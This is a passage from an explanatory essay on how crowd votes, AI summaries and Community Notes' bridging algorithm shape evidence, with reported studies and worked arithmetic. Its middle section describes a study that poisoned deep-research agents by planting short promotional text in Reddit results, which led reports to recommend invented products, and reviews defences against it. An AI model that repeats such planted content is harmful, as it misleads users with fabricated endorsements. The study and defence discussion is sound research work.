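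Whether a summary should include a rare view depends on what the reader wants to know. If someone asks what people think of a new tax, they mainly need the proportions, and the summary can leave out a view held by 1%. But a reader asking what to do with a wet phone needs information that could change the decision, even if few people mention it. If the battery warning had only a 2% chance of applying to the reader's phone, and ignoring it would then cost $500, the expected loss would be $10, which easily justifies adding a sentence.

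This reasoning requires an estimate of how likely the warning is to be true, because people can invent alarming claims about almost anything. Ten similar warnings may all come from a single rumour. A model can check a factual warning against other sources, such as the manufacturer's instructions, and then report it, qualify it or drop it.

Similarly, Kim and colleagues explain that under US rules on public comments, the quality of the arguments and the range of perspectives matter, not the number of submissions. A court can overturn an agency's rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. An agency that asked AI only for the most common views could therefore miss an objection it was legally required to answer.

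### Asking the model to count first

Making the model count before it writes may help it get the proportions right. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many of the texts were, for example, positive or negative, and then to write a summary that reflected those numbers. They tested five models on sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly balanced, and the rest had a three-to-one majority for one side or the other.

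Counting had mixed results. It helped most when the prompt also told the model to think step by step, be fair, or act as an unbiased person. Larger models benefited more than the smallest, Llama 3-8B, which in one example skipped the counting and went straight to the summary. The fairest summaries came from prompts that supplied the true counts, so part of the difficulty seems to be the counting itself.

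By one measure, the summaries of political tweets hardly improved. With an ordinary prompt, each model's rate of unfair summaries was between 66.4% and 66.7%, and adding only the counting instruction changed it by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Two-thirds of the sets of tweets were lopsided, so we would expect these rates if nearly all summaries of lopsided sets were rated unfair and nearly all summaries of balanced sets were rated fair. The models may have written even-handed summaries whatever the input, or the measure may be unable to detect partial improvements.

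A developer could have a separate program classify and count the comments, then give the model the totals. This would avoid the model's counting errors, but the program could still misclassify comments or lack a category for some of them. If it counts only comments for and against rice, the ten battery warnings are in neither total, and the summary may omit them.

A summarizer can also count either comments or votes. Comments represent only the people who wrote something. Votes represent more people, but herding and position bias affect the totals. "78% of users recommend rice" doesn't show which was counted, while "70 of the 90 comments that took a side recommend rice" does.

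### How do summaries affect readers?

These distortions would matter less if readers ignored the summaries or checked them against the thread. In a preregistered experiment, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people, in standard deviations, compared with having no summary:

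| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Attitudes moved towards the summary in both cases, leaving the two groups about half a standard deviation apart. The effects on intentions and policy support were clear only for summaries about harms. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. The researchers measured these changes at the time, so the experiment can't show how long they last.

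A summary can also influence people without containing false statements. Dolan's report for the news site PsyPost, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), describes a study in which AI summaries of history shifted readers' opinions even when the information was accurate. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading one written by a human.

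Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, ran the experiment most similar to reading a Reddit summary. They showed 144 people simulated discussion threads, sometimes with the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and sometimes with a written summary of the arguments. People conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentages than when they read only the comments. The written summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and people who read them changed their opinions less.

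The "70 of 100" in the third wet-phone summary corrects a false impression of balance, but it may also persuade more people to use rice. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain, because Govers and colleagues used threads written by GPT-4.5 and recruited only American participants. Liu and Zhang found that AI summaries alone did not significantly change public sentiment on Weibo.

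Summaries may also change what people write next. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. People who saw an AI summary wrote better comments but engaged less with the discussion, and their comments were more similar to the summary. On a real site, another AI system might later read those comments as separate opinions, even though many of them would repeat points from the first summary. Repetition influenced the models most in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues.

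## Can bought votes and planted posts change what AI systems say?

A seller of drying sachets who pushed a comment to the top of the wet-phone thread used to reach only the people who opened the thread. If 300 people read the thread and an AI system draws on it for 5,000 answers, the same number of votes gets the comment to far more people, most of whom never see the votes.

Generative engine optimization is marketers' term for getting a brand into AI answers. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes companies planting posts and comments on Reddit so that chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinion. Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, said they would ban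 new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators complained that companies were using the subreddit to influence AI search engines.

The people who sell this service say it works. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM tries to get brands cited, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day, though Reddit had since removed some of them. She benefits if the method appears to work, and a citation doesn't show that the post changed the answer. Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, expects the tactic to fail before long, as link farms did after Google began to penalize them. Link farms were networks of web pages built to raise other pages in Google's results.

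### How common are fake votes?

Reddit says it revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, a figure Huffman first gave in June 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), and Reddit repeated in July. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* also reports that about 25,000 spam posts and comments are caught each day. Reddit announced that users were seeing 20% less spam, compared with the previous three months according to Engadget, but with a year earlier according to The Star.

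Reddit's users cast about 66 million upvotes a day in 2022, so two million fake votes a day would have been about 3% of that. Spread evenly, they would have added only a quarter of a vote to the average post or comment. But buyers presumably concentrate their votes on a few items, where they can decide the order.

The figure also covers only the votes that Reddit caught. If Reddit catches 90% of fake votes, about 220,000 a day get through, and if it catches half, about two million do. A 2018 case gives a rough idea of how much routine moderation misses. Reddit banned 944 accounts that year that were tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that 282 of them had earned karma, and that moderation had removed 145 of those, about half, before the investigation began. That share doesn't include accounts that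 nobody found.

In November 2026, Novaknown, a little-known news site, also found sellers advertising Reddit upvotes at two cents each. That price suggests that cost deters few buyers, but the ads don't show that the votes arrive or survive Reddit's checks.

Planted comments are harder to count than fake votes because they can look like genuine enthusiasm. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analyzed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, 11.3% of brand mentions came from the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the share was 31%, compared with an expected 8%. But those accounts were on average as old as accounts in a comparison group and active in as many subreddits, so they could belong to paid promoters or to people who love one brand of knife.

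### Where a few votes matter most

Bought votes have the most influence where there are few real votes. Ten bought votes put any comment first in a thread where every comment has a score between 1 and 4, but they change nothing on a post with a score of 13,000, which is typical of r/popular.

A comment's rank within its thread, not its absolute score, seems to matter for Reddit Answers. Goyal and colleagues' estimates imply that moving from the middle of a thread to the top would multiply a comment's odds of selection by about six, whether the move took five votes or five thousand. This holds only if votes cause selection, which their audit couldn't establish.

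The system finds threads with low-scoring opening posts less often. That gives small threads some protection, but much less than a busy thread gets from having a hundred times as many voters.

Revoking a fake vote also doesn't undo all its effects. Early fake votes attract real ones, as the experiments with planted votes showed, and a higher position brings more readers. If Reddit removes ten fake upvotes a day later, the real votes that followed them stay in the score, and the AI answers given in the meantime have already reached people.

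### An independent test of planted text

The best independent evidence on planted text comes from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study of AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription.

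User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and most of these were from Reddit. Different questions on a topic often led to the same pages. For each system, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that the system retrieved for two or more questions. Someone who alters such a page could therefore affect answers to questions without knowing their exact wording.

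The researchers used software to alter search results on their way to the AI system, without posting anything online. The software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the result for one page. In one case, a sentence added to the result for a Reddit thread led Co-STORM to call a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin "highly recommended". The team then repeated the test with entire Reddit threads, adding about 130 words at the end and altering three pages per topic.

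| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search snippets, one page altered** | | | |
| System retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report named the invented product | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| The same, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| **Full threads, three pages altered** | | | |
| Report named the invented product | 19% | 31% | 18% |
| The same, counting only runs that retrieved an altered page | 53% | 41% | 30% |

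The paper's abstract highlights the range of 38% to 51%, which counts only runs in which the altered page came up. Across all runs, the range is 22% to 37%.

The snippet test also makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. A search engine chooses which part of a page to show and may not choose a new comment, but the researchers' software always added the planted text, which made up about a third of a typical snippet. In the test with full threads, the planted text was at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, but it still reached about a fifth of the reports from two systems and almost a third from the other.

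Results varied by topic. When the altered page came up, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 16 questions per topic.

After hearing that supplement subreddits were dealing with real attacks, the team adapted 460 more questions from posts in such communities and ran them through Co-STORM. Planted text promoting a nonexistent compound reached the system in 99 cases, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound.

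These experiments don't show how often planting succeeds in practice. The researchers didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation, and all three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They also couldn't test commercial systems without publishing falsehoods on the live web. The exposure of commercial systems seems to differ widely. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini's research tool, compared with three out of 748 from OpenAI's.

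The experiments didn't involve votes either. Zhang and colleagues expect bought upvotes would help an attacker by moving a comment up the page, where a search engine or an AI system is more likely to read it. A test of this would show a system the same planted comment at the bottom and at the top of a thread, with low and high scores.

### What Reddit does about it

In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would label permitted automated accounts and ask suspicious ones to prove that a person is behind them, for example with a passkey or Face ID. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Huffman said that these requests would be rare and most users would never get one. PPC Land reports that Reddit was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day at the time. Bots are a serious threat to a site that depends on votes, and bot spam had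 already brought down the short-lived relaunch of Digg, an older rival.

Reddit later clarified its rules to forbid using scripts or AI agents to create accounts in bulk. Reddit says a single automated account can still post if it carries the label and follows the other rules. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that in October the company announced it would require people to log in to read the site, partly to curb scraping and automated traffic.

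These measures target bots, but people can plant comments too. A passkey shows that a person is probably present, but not that they have only one account or that nobody is paying them.

Much of the remaining work falls to volunteer moderators. Of the 154 million posts and comments that disappeared from Reddit in the second half of 2025, moderators removed over 81 million, about two-thirds of them with automated tools. Many of the items moderators removed were only off topic or badly formatted. This defence also depends on independent moderators. Ahmed told Bloomberg that some of her customers had gained citations by running their own subreddits, where the company with something to sell also decides what to remove.

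### What AI developers could do

An AI developer could block user-written sites entirely. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, blocking eight sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia. Co-STORM then retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score that another model gave its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that the real loss is larger, because the score barely reflects where the information came from and blocking removes people's first-hand experience. That is plausible, but they measured only a small loss.

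Filtering out suspicious text worked badly. A common filter flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability, because some older attacks used garbled text. The planted passages were more fluent than ordinary comments, so this filter would have removed real people's writing and kept the advertising. The team also estimated that having a model check every user-written snippet would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, but did not measure how many planted passages this would catch.

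A third approach is to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such checks are ineffective because an altered report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions within one topic resembled each other. That comparison is weak, and comparing two clean reports on the same question would be fairer. Even so, one added recommendation in a report of about 500 words is hard to notice without checking whether the product exists.

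### When AI answers return as comments

AI output can distort crowd evidence even when nobody intends to manipulate it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a wet phone, read that rice works, and repeat this on Reddit. Others upvote the comment, and the next AI system retrieves it or trains on it as one more person's opinion. Reddit allows this. Huffman called AI-written posts annoying but said the company's current aim is to make sure a real person is behind each account.

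Readers may not notice such comments. In an experiment that Reddit had not authorized, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments over about four months on r/changemyview, where people award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The comments won 137 deltas, just under 8 per 100 comments, and Novaknown reports that participants apparently didn't realize they were arguing with AI. A delta is a form of approval similar to an upvote. The human check would not have stopped the experiment, because the researchers running the accounts were human.

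The loop can make an error persist much as position bias does, except that people copy the AI instead of automatically choosing the top answer. Suppose an AI system repeats whatever most comments in a thread recommend, 20% of new commenters copy its answer, and 60% of the others prefer moving air. If rice is ahead when the system first reads the thread, moving air gets only 48% of the new comments, so rice stays ahead indefinitely.

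A system that reports proportions does less damage. Suppose the first ten comments are planted and all recommend rice, while 60% of the people who judge for themselves prefer moving air. If nobody copies the AI, rice loses its majority once the thread has about 60 comments. If half of the new commenters instead ask the AI and recommend rice or moving air in the proportions it reports, rice still loses its majority, but only once the thread has about 370 comments.

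## Does ranking by agreement between opposed groups give better evidence?

Under popularity ranking, every vote adds the same amount to the score, so a large or well-organized group can put its favourite first. Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree, so like-minded voters gain much less by voting together.

Polis, an online consultation tool, used this idea before it had a name. It groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements, then highlights statements that every group tends to support. In 2015 the Taiwanese platform vTaiwan used Polis to survey opinion on the ride-hailing service UberX, according to reframe[Tech], a German technology project. The project recommends such methods more for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no questions or subjects on which people have entrenched positions.

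Twitter, now X, began testing Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers wrote short notes adding context to potentially misleading posts and rated each other's notes. At first, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters. On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, and it later renamed the program Community Notes. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) argued for using the approach on social media generally, and *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) extended it beyond ranking.

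### Eight hundred people and two hundred people

Suppose that 1,000 people rate two items. They belong to two groups that usually disagree, one four times as large as the other. The simplest bridging score multiplies the approval rates of the two groups:

| | Group 1 (800 people) | Group 2 (200 people) | Total approvals | Product of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 90% | 10% | 740 | 0.09 |
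| Item B | 65% | 65% | 650 | 0.42 |

Ranking by the product instead of by popularity moves B ahead of A. If group 1 grew to 8,000 people with the same opinions, A's lead in approvals would rise from 90 to 1,890, but the products would not change.

This protects the smaller group from being outvoted but also gives each of its members more influence. One extra approval from group 2 raises A's product 36 times as much as one from group 1. Someone who wants to manipulate the ranking therefore gains most from accounts that seem to belong to the smaller group.

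The table does not show which item is true. Item A could be an accurate correction of a false story that group 2 likes, and item B could be a bland remark that offends few people.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Real raters don't come with group labels, so Community Notes infers their viewpoints from their past ratings. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, gave this formula for predicting it:

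predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which captures how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the part of its approval that neither lenient raters nor shared viewpoints explain.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's factor and the note's factor, which place both on one scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. If they have opposite signs, it goes down.

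The algorithm starts with a table of who gave which rating to which note and has no information about anyone's politics. It looks for the values that minimize the following sum over all ratings r:

(r − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

The first term is the prediction error. The other two penalize large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors. The algorithm therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's general helpfulness.

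A small example shows the effect of the heavier penalty. Suppose that ten raters of average leniency all call a note helpful, and that μ is 0.17, roughly its value on X. The model then has to explain the remaining 0.83 of each rating, either by the note's intercept or by a match in viewpoint. With the raters' factors fixed, the note's intercept comes out as follows:

| Who rated the note | Light penalty on intercepts (0.03) | Actual penalty (0.15) |
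|---|---|---|
| Ten raters with a factor of +0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Five at +0.5 and five at −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. With the actual penalty, a note with unanimous support from one side does not reach that threshold, but a note with the same number of supportive ratings from both sides does.

Suppose that, for items A and B, group 1 has a factor of +0.5 and group 2 has −0.5. X now scales the penalties to the average note, which has about 70 ratings, so they have little effect on a note with 1,000. The intercept is then roughly the approval expected from a rater halfway between the groups, minus μ. This is 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33 for A and 0.65 − 0.17 = 0.48 for B, so only B qualifies. A note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. A's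 factor is 0.8, so it fails this test too.

The rule does not require equal approval from the two groups. A note approved by everyone in group 1 and 60% of group 2 would have an intercept of 0.63 and a factor of 0.4, and would pass both tests.

### Do raters still judge independently?

In the 2022 version, a note needs five ratings before it can get a status, and a rater must have rated at least ten notes to count. The algorithm fits the model once, gives each note a provisional status, and drops raters whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time. It then refits the model without them. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of the raters and ratings.

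The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it also rewards people for predicting the result. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a second incentive of this kind, in which new contributors must earn "rating impact" before they can write notes. Their rating impact rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status. A newcomer who thinks a note is good but expects it to fail therefore has a reason to rate it "not helpful".

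Twitter made it harder for raters to copy each other directly by publishing ratings only after 48 hours and judging raters only on ratings they gave before a note received a status. But raters can guess from a note's subject and wording how others will rate it, so their errors can be correlated even if they never see each other's ratings.

### What X has added, and who else uses the method

The core of the algorithm has changed little. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's own team, reports that X still uses a single viewpoint factor and typically a threshold of 0.40. X expects to add more factors as its data grow, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Selvam and colleagues warn that extra factors might pick up differences in writing style or humour instead of ideology.

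Around this core, X has built further checks:

- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more.
- X recalculates the score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note has to collect more ratings.
- X looks for accounts that rate notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings.
- X recalculates the score using only ratings it asked contributors for. If the two scores differ too much, X does not show the note.
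- Raters can tick reasons for their rating, and X uses these to identify notes that are inaccurate or abusive.

The fourth check asks a sample of contributors for ratings, which makes the result depend less on who chooses to rate a note. People normally choose what to rate, as they do with ordinary upvotes, so a note can attract mostly those who care strongly about it.

Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. For notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta relies on its users' judgment instead of outside fact-checking organizations, according to its *Community Notes*. By July 2025, about 70,000 Meta users had written some 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 6% of them. TikTok had more than 80,000 contributors. Truong and colleagues, who collected these figures, note that neither company gives researchers access to its data. X publishes its code and ratings, so nearly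 all the evidence comes from X.

### Does bridging choose better notes than a majority?

X changed its rule in February 2022, so the two methods can be compared on the same site. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the change, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, and their ratings of each other's notes formed less distinct clusters. This also held for contributors active in both periods. Yet their negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total.

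The evidence on quality is weaker. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The algorithm's own estimate of the notes' helpfulness hardly changed. Because the comparison is between periods, any improvement could also be due to better writing or changes in who took part, rather than better selection. Bridging gave a status to fewer notes than the majority rule did.

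Twitter ran a more direct test in December 2021 with 7,387 of its users. Some saw a post that might be misleading by itself, and others saw it with a note. Wojcik and colleagues report that notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 41% for notes chosen by bridging. Republicans found the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points.

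The gap between 22% and 41% probably overstates the advantage. Twitter used this survey of only 38 notes to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison has usually benefited from some luck. In a second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, notes chosen by the winning algorithm reduced agreement by 26%. Twitter did not test the majority rule again, so we can't tell how much of the advantage would have remained. The surveys also measured persuasion, so a convincing but wrong note could have counted as a success.

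The best figure on accuracy comes from researchers led by the University of California San Diego, whose reviewers included a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor. They checked 205 randomly chosen notes on Covid-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, 97% were accurate, 2% were partly accurate and 0.5% were inaccurate. That is a much better record than the top-voted diagnoses in the dermatology study, though the tasks differ. The researchers had no comparison group of notes chosen by majority vote, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy was due to bridging.

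In October 2025, bridging kept a false note from being published. The proposed note said that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Contributors never approved it, but people shared screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). An AI system that reads proposed notes as well as approved ones could also rely on a false note that was never approved.

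### How many useful notes never appear?

Bridging avoids showing bad notes partly by showing few notes at all. Selvam and colleagues give the status of the 1.85 million notes written on X by January 2025:

| Status | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Helpful, and therefore shown | 7.9% |
| Not helpful | 4.0% |
| Needs more ratings | 88.1% |

Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes shown peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had dropped to 8.2% by May 2025. A low share is reasonable if most notes are bad or unnecessary, but they also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

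Notes can fail because raters disagree or because too few people rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* attributes most of the backlog to a shortage of raters, since volunteers write far more notes than other volunteers can evaluate.

Truong and colleagues ran simulations that also suggest scarce ratings are a large part of the problem. They created artificial raters and notes with known qualities, then ran X's published algorithm on the resulting ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed 30% to 40% even without polarized or dishonest raters, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in how lenient they were. The tests with full and sparse ratings also differed in how much note quality varied, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap.

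In the simulations, many of the notes shown were also below the threshold for true helpfulness, and when the notes themselves were highly polarized, nearly 80% of those shown were. This doesn't contradict the 97% accuracy of the vaccine notes, because the simulations count a note as unhelpful if its true intercept is under 0.40, even narrowly, and don't measure whether it is false. In the simplest sparse condition, the shown notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

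Disagreement matters most on political subjects. ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. The formula makes this likely, because if group 2 rejects an accurate note for contradicting a claim the group likes, the note's ratings look exactly like item A's. Bridging therefore hides true notes that only one side accepts along with partisan ones.

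Poynter (2025) reports that Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organization, has proposed a lower threshold of agreement. Maldita found that 8.3% of proposed notes became visible, compared with up to 15.2% of those that linked to a fact-checking organization. A lower threshold would make some accurate notes visible, but it would also let through notes that please only one side. At a threshold of 0.30, item A would pass the intercept test, but its factor would still keep it from being shown.

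The gaps may also grow if people stop writing notes because theirs are never shown publicly. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that this happens to most notes by most note writers. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, according to Truong and colleagues.

For an AI system, a missing note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is accurate. Bridging also does little to improve coverage. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that bridging systems may amplify mainstream views at the expense of minority ones, and the product rule does this to any opinion that only one group holds. A system asked what people think about a tax would need to report both items A and B, and how much each group approves of them, instead of only the item with the higher bridging score.

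### Do notes reduce sharing?

When Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and not to others, those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. The University of Rochester reports that users were also 32% more likely to delete their own posts when the notes on them were public than when the notes stayed private. That comparison was not randomized, and the posts that earned public notes may have been more plainly wrong.

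However, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the program significantly reduced retweets and likes of misleading posts overall. Both results can be true if notes work but arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours and a half-life of about six hours for reposts, so half of a post's reposts happen in the first six hours. If reposting keeps halving at that rate, only 5% of reposts happen after 26 hours. A note that cuts those by 30% would reduce the total by 1.5%.

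ISD's median delay was shorter, at just over 15 hours. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of reposts would still be to come when the note appeared, and the note would prevent about 5% of the total. These are rough estimates, since some posts spread for days. The delay can be longer in a fast-moving crisis. In ISD's sample of widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

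Delay matters less for AI retrieval than for X's users, because a system that finds a post a month later can read any note attached by then. Waiting doesn't help if contributors never agree on a note.

### Can coordinated raters defeat it?

Blocking a note takes less coordination than creating agreement, because an accurate note fails if one side rejects it. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who marked down helpful notes from one side but otherwise rated honestly. When these raters made up 20% of the total, the share of that side's notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. If the honest raters were also polarized or preferred to rate one side's notes, as few as 5% could be enough. The simulation included only the core algorithm and one filter, so the results may not hold with all of X's current checks in place.

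Groups have tried to sway note ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had already appeared on X, and it lost its status after about a day. This suggests that the campaign worked, but other raters could also have changed the result. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

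Coordinated raters can also push weak notes up by making a few accounts look like they belong to people with different views. Selvam and colleagues ran an offline simulation with real ratings and estimated that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. They estimated that this would cost about $30 per note, mostly to maintain the accounts. By comparison, sellers have advertised Reddit upvotes at two cents each, so ten would cost 20 cents.

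The estimate covers only the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and ignores the genuine raters who would respond once a weak note became visible. The team's main remedy was the check that counts only ratings X has requested. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to roughly $3,000. X introduced a version of this check before the study appeared. Four of the study's authors work on Community Notes, so an outside evaluation of the full system would be more convincing.

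### What if both groups are wrong?

Partisanship is one reason voters make the same mistakes, and bridging is good at removing its effect, but bridging can't remove an error that both groups share. Suppose that half of the raters in each group would approve a note if they judged it on the facts alone. A popular misconception adds 20 percentage points to approval in both groups, and partisanship adds another 30 in group 1 and subtracts 30 in group 2. Approval is then 100% in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

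If the two groups have 800 and 200 people, the total vote shows 88% approval, which is 38 points too high. Giving the groups equal weight lowers this to 70%, which removes the partisan error but leaves the 20-point error from the misconception. More raters would not help, for the same reason that Condorcet's theorem fails when most voters are likely to be wrong.

In the wet-phone thread, bridging could make the wrong answer, rice, look better supported. Suppose 80% of each group approves of rice and 20% of each approves of moving air. Rice leads by four to one in votes, but by sixteen to one in the product of the two groups' approval rates (0.64 to 0.04). The Community Notes formula gives rice an intercept of 0.63 and a factor of zero, like an ideal note that appeals equally to everyone.

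The value of agreement as evidence depends on which groups agree. The algorithm's single factor captures the largest divide among raters, which on X is typically political. Agreement between left and right is useful evidence about a claim that favors one side, but it is weak evidence about how to dry a wet phone, because people's politics probably have no bearing on whether they know how. A divide between repair technicians and everyone else would be more informative, but the algorithm would find it only if it explained much of how people vote.

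Both groups may also depend on the same sources. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) notes that crowds tend to rely on work by professional fact-checkers. This helps when that work is good, but it makes agreement between the groups less independent than it looks. Where reliable sources are scarce, both sides may lack the same information. In its advice on extending notes beyond the United States, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, said that contributors ideally need independent media to support their notes and freedom to take part without fear.

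Defenders of Community Notes reply that raters judge more than whether they agree with a note. According to openparliament.ca, a representative of X told Canadian parliamentarians that raters consider whether a note has a high-quality citation, addresses the post's claim directly, is easy to understand and uses neutral language. The reasons raters tick also affect the outcome, as *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) describes a stage at which X refits its model using agreement on these reasons.

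This is a good reply if raters check the sources. Suppose 20% of each group already knows that rice does no good. A note against rice links to a clear test, and half of the other raters read it and are convinced, so 60% of each group is now informed. If a fifth of the remaining 40% approve of the note anyway, its approval is 68% in both groups and its intercept is 0.51, which is high enough for the note to appear. Without the link, approval would be 36% and the intercept 0.19.

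The vaccine notes fit this explanation, since 49% cited sources such as peer-reviewed studies and another 44% cited news stories or fact-checkers. But there is plenty of vaccine research to cite. A note recommending rice could cite a well-known magazine, use neutral language and answer the question directly, and raters on both sides could approve of it for those reasons.

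## How can votes be used in training and retrieval without treating them as truth?

A text that opposing groups both approve of can still be wrong, but winning over both groups is harder than collecting votes from one. Approval from both is therefore a better goal for a model than a high vote score, provided a separate process checks the facts.

### Training AI writers on ratings from both sides

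Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting AI systems write Community Notes while people continued to do all the rating. The team, which included members of X's staff, also suggested training the AI writers on those ratings. They called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work as follows:

1. A language model drafts a note.
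2. A reward model predicts how various types of raters would rate it.
3. From these predictions, the system estimates the note's intercept, the measure of cross-group approval that Community Notes uses.
4. Training makes notes with a high estimated intercept more likely.

Unlike a reward model trained on Reddit scores, this one would give little reward to a note that pleases one side and annoys the other. But Li and colleagues warned that a model might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are inaccurate. It might also adopt a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggested rewarding novel approaches too.

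*Truth with a Twist* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.039 between persuasive language in notes and their helpfulness ratings. But notes that oversimplified consequences tended to get higher ratings, so a model trained on ratings could learn to oversimplify too.

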